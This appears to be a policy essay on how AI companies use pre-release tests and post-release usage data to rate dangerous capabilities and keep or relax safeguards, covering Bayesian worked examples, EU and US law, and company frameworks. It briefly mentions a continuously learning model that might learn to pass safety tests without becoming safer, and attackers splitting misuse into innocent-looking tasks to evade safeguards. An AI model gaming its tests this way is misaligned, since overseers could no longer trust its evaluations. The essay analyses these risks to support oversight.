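The Initiative suggests limiting how far such a model may drift from the tested version, and repeating the tests automatically if it drifts further. But the model might then learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. In January 2026, the Initiative wrote that the leading models did not yet learn continuously on a large scale.

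An outdated test is a reason to test again rather than rely on the company's usage logs. Those logs may contain no successes only because few people tried, as with the ten failed attempts in the previous section. And if the company waits for usage data to settle the question, someone must be exposed to a danger before it responds. Releasing a model in stages exposes fewer people, but the employees and vetted partners who get it first are also the least likely to attack anyone with it.

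### Believing whichever source shows more

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do. This suggests a rule under which the company assumes a model is at least as capable as the best performance anyone has got out of it, whether in a test or in ordinary use. By this rule, the two users' solution to the hypergraph problem would override Epoch AI's score of zero.

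OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with laws on advanced AI, comes close to this position. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the abilities that could appear in real use and misuse. It has gone further and treated models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that they had.

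This rule tends to overestimate what a model can do, because the highest of several uncertain results is often too high. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests for an ability that its model lacks, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A service with hundreds of millions of users will also almost certainly receive some mistaken or invented reports of success. If later failures can never lower the estimate, a single error could keep a restriction in place permanently.

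Verification removes most of this bias, but it takes time, and the company has to decide what to do in the meantime.

One verified success doesn't show how reliable a model is, so the rule also suits decisions about misuse better than a hospital's choice of a medical chatbot.

### Using different evidence for different decisions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains why the best source of evidence can depend on the danger. Outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous skill than the company's testers do, so Google wants its tests for misuse to be conservative. But it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than its own staff do, so it may use evidence of its own progress as well as tests when it assesses whether a model could speed up that research. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's reliance on its staff's experience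 with Mythos Preview.

OpenAI gives usage data a larger role for harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. It argues in its governance framework that measures such as post-release monitoring may address these risks better than pre-release tests. A test can measure how persuasive a message is, but the harm from a campaign also depends on who sends the messages, how many they send and who reads them.

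Bowen and colleagues separate the evidence differently, by testing each model with and without its safeguards. If a model has a dangerous ability but its safeguards reliably block harmful requests, the company may be able to offer it through an API with restrictions, but should not publish its weights. Records of misuse can help the company check whether the safeguards still work, but they don't establish what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

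One decision often depends on several questions, which makes it hard to divide up the evidence. For example, whether to relax a filter on questions about viruses depends on what the model can do, how many people would misuse it and how well the filter works. If its logs showed little misuse, a company that wanted to relax the filter could present the decision as only a question about the rate of misuse. This would be harder if the company had announced in advance what evidence it would need.

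### When to keep a safeguard: a worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how these questions fit together. Suppose a safeguard costs a company and its users 1 unit, and lacking it costs 50 if the model turns out to have a dangerous ability. If *p* is the chance that the model has the ability, the expected cost of removing the safeguard is 50*p*. Keeping it is therefore the cheaper choice as long as

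*p* > 1 ÷ 50 = 2%

After its tests, the company puts the chance at 20%. It then finds ten competent attempts at the dangerous task in its records. The safeguard blocked none of them, and all ten failed. Suppose a model with the ability would succeed in 10% of attempts. Such a model would fail ten times in a row with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while a model without the ability would always fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives

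new chance = (0.20 × 0.35) ÷ (0.20 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 8%

The safeguard should stay, because removing it has an expected loss of 4, compared with only 1 for keeping it. The company would need to see 24 failures in a row to bring the chance that the model is capable below 2%. If a capable model succeeded in only 1% of attempts, ten failures would lower that chance only to 18%, and the company would need 250 in a row to bring it below 2%.

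If a model without the ability can't succeed at all, one verified success proves that the model has the ability, however many failures came before it. Those failures still help the company estimate how often the model succeeds, but they are no longer evidence that the ability is missing.

An unverified report falls in between. Suppose many failures have left a 1% chance that the model has the ability, and the company has removed the safeguard. Someone then reports a success, and such a report is ten times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a chance of about 9%. The company should therefore restore the safeguard while it checks the report.

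About ten out of eleven such reports would be false. Even if the company paid the full cost of the safeguard each time, it would spend 11 units to avoid a loss of 50. That is worthwhile only if the company removes the safeguard whenever a report proves false, because otherwise the costs would keep adding up. The company could ignore a rumour that was only one and a half times as likely if the ability were real as if it were not, because the chance that the ability is real would rise only to 1.5%.

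Other costs lead to different decisions. The table again starts at 20% and assumes that a capable model succeeds in 10% of attempts.

| Cost of the safeguard | Cost of lacking it when needed | Keep it while the chance exceeds | Decision after ten failures | Failures needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% | keep | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 10% | remove | 8 |
| 20 | 50 | 40% | remove | 0 |
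| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | keep | 53 |

Withdrawing a popular model might count as a loss of 20. At a 20% chance, that loss would be too large to justify even before the ten failures, and the company should look for a less disruptive safeguard. A biological attack that happened because the safeguard was missing might count as a loss of 1,000. Dozens of failures would then not be enough to justify removing a filter that causes little disruption.

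The expected harm from lacking a safeguard also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how quickly the company could respond. If the company concludes from its records that attempts are half as common as it had thought, the expected harm falls from 50 to 25, and the company should keep the safeguard only while the chance exceeds 4%. If monitoring would let the company restore the safeguard in time to prevent four-fifths of the harm, the expected harm falls from 50 to 10. The limit then rises to 10%, so the company could remove the safeguard at 8%.

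Usage data can thus justify a weaker safeguard without showing that the model is less capable. But the safeguard may have discouraged attempts at misuse, in which case they would become more common without it. Quick detection also helps little if the harm happens all at once, or if the company has published the weights and can't restore the safeguard.

Real companies can't measure these quantities precisely, but they could at least announce how much risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety policies and found that defining risk tolerance was one of their weakest points, with no company scoring above 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so an outsider can't tell whether an 8% chance would be high enough to keep a safeguard.

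### What laws require after release

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of severe, large-scale harm. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release and to keep an up-to-date Model Report explaining why they consider each model's risks acceptable.

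In applying these rules, OpenAI says it will reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections to other systems that increase the risk, and a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip this update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it considers the model similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable one within a month.

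A user's verified success at a dangerous task would probably count as reasonable grounds, though OpenAI doesn't list it as an example. A company must act on evidence that a model is riskier than it thought, but doesn't have to act on evidence that it is safer. The rules for updating a report, as OpenAI describes them, don't forbid a company to lower its risk estimate, so that decision depends on whether the company can still justify its assessment.

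California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Discovering a new ability without causing harm may not trigger either reporting duty.

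Neither state rates models itself, so companies' own policies determine whether usage data can lower a rating. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This could discourage companies from making precise promises. A company that promised to retest a model within a week of any verified case of it succeeding at a dangerous task would risk a fine if it took two weeks. It could reduce that risk by promising only to consider new evidence "as appropriate", which would be hard to break.

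The 2026 report on monitoring by Rao, Keller and colleagues at NIST divides monitoring into six kinds. The report creates no legal duties, but this division can help companies write more precise rules, because the kinds matter for different decisions. For example, signs of attack or misuse, unlike most service outages, are a reason to re-examine safeguards.

### How company policies treat new evidence

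Company policies contain more detailed rules than these laws. The main policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's safety framework and two frameworks from OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) describes the older one, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer governance framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements.

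| Company | What prompts a new assessment | Who decides | May usage data lower a rating or weaken safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A regular report every three to six months, a much more capable release, or a much riskier internal model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not for protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons, but staff use can help keep a model below the AI research threshold |
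| OpenAI | A material change in abilities or use, a serious incident, or a six-monthly check | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The governance framework has no explicit rule |
| Google | A new version with materially greater abilities, or information from monitoring and incidents | An internal governance body | Little attempted misuse can justify lighter safeguards |

Anthropic's policy would not require a separate analysis if customers found that a model already on sale could help make biological weapons, because its triggers concern new public releases and the risks of misaligned or research-automating models inside the company. Anthropic could wait for its next regular report, up to six months later, though it could also act sooner. It has more clearly limited its freedom to weaken safeguards. It promises to keep its protections against known types of chemical and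 biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, so a year without attempted misuse would not be enough reason to remove them.

Anthropic and Google define their thresholds for AI research differently. Anthropic's is met if the company observes "or expects" AI to double the pace of progress, so a forecast can be enough. One of Google's is met only if staff have already used a model to speed up AI development substantially. This is easier to verify, and high test scores alone cannot trigger it, but the company may recognise the danger only after the acceleration has begun. A separate Google threshold covers models able to automate a whole research team's work, whether or not anyone has used them that way.

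Google is also the most explicit about relaxing safeguards. Under its framework, safeguards would need to be stronger if records show frequent attempts at misuse, but "would not have to be so strong" if attempts are unlikely. Relaxing safeguards is reasonable if few people want to misuse the model, but not if the records miss attackers who hide their purpose or go elsewhere because of the safeguards. Google may also consider whether a rival's model has the same ability and weaker protection, since its own model would then add less risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risks against one another, they could all lower their standards.

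Google says that after releasing a model, it draws on evidence from user feedback, its logs, social media and reports from trusted partners (Google, 2026). It also says that the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a process that uses tests and usage data in turn. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before moving it from research to staff use, and again before public release. Staff use the model in their work, and OpenAI re-examines the warnings its monitors raised during this period before it offers its most capable models to the public. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the model.

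After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search its records for misuse, and can combine evidence from several accounts. This could help it detect attacks like the 2025 espionage campaign, in which hackers divided their work into innocent-looking tasks. The company also investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm. These investigations can give an earlier warning than the incident reports that state laws require.

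OpenAI has already raised a rating as evidence accumulated. In August 2026, it thought its Astra model might reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, the company concluded that the model had reached that level. Constantin reports that OpenAI has also been rewriting the framework. A clear rule for lowering a rating would be a useful addition, because a company that can only raise ratings may become reluctant to do so.

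At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but under the *Preparedness Framework* the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and an independent trust normally learn of it afterward. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose similar risks anyway.

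Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. They often found it unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. The companies have since revised several of these policies. A low score shows only that a company promised little in writing, not that it acted carelessly.

Outside review could make these decisions more credible, but Anthropic's policy doesn't always require it. An outsider must review a risk report if it covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, review is required only if the trust asks for it. So when Anthropic decides that a model is below the threshold, as it did with Mythos Preview, the policy doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will check that decision.
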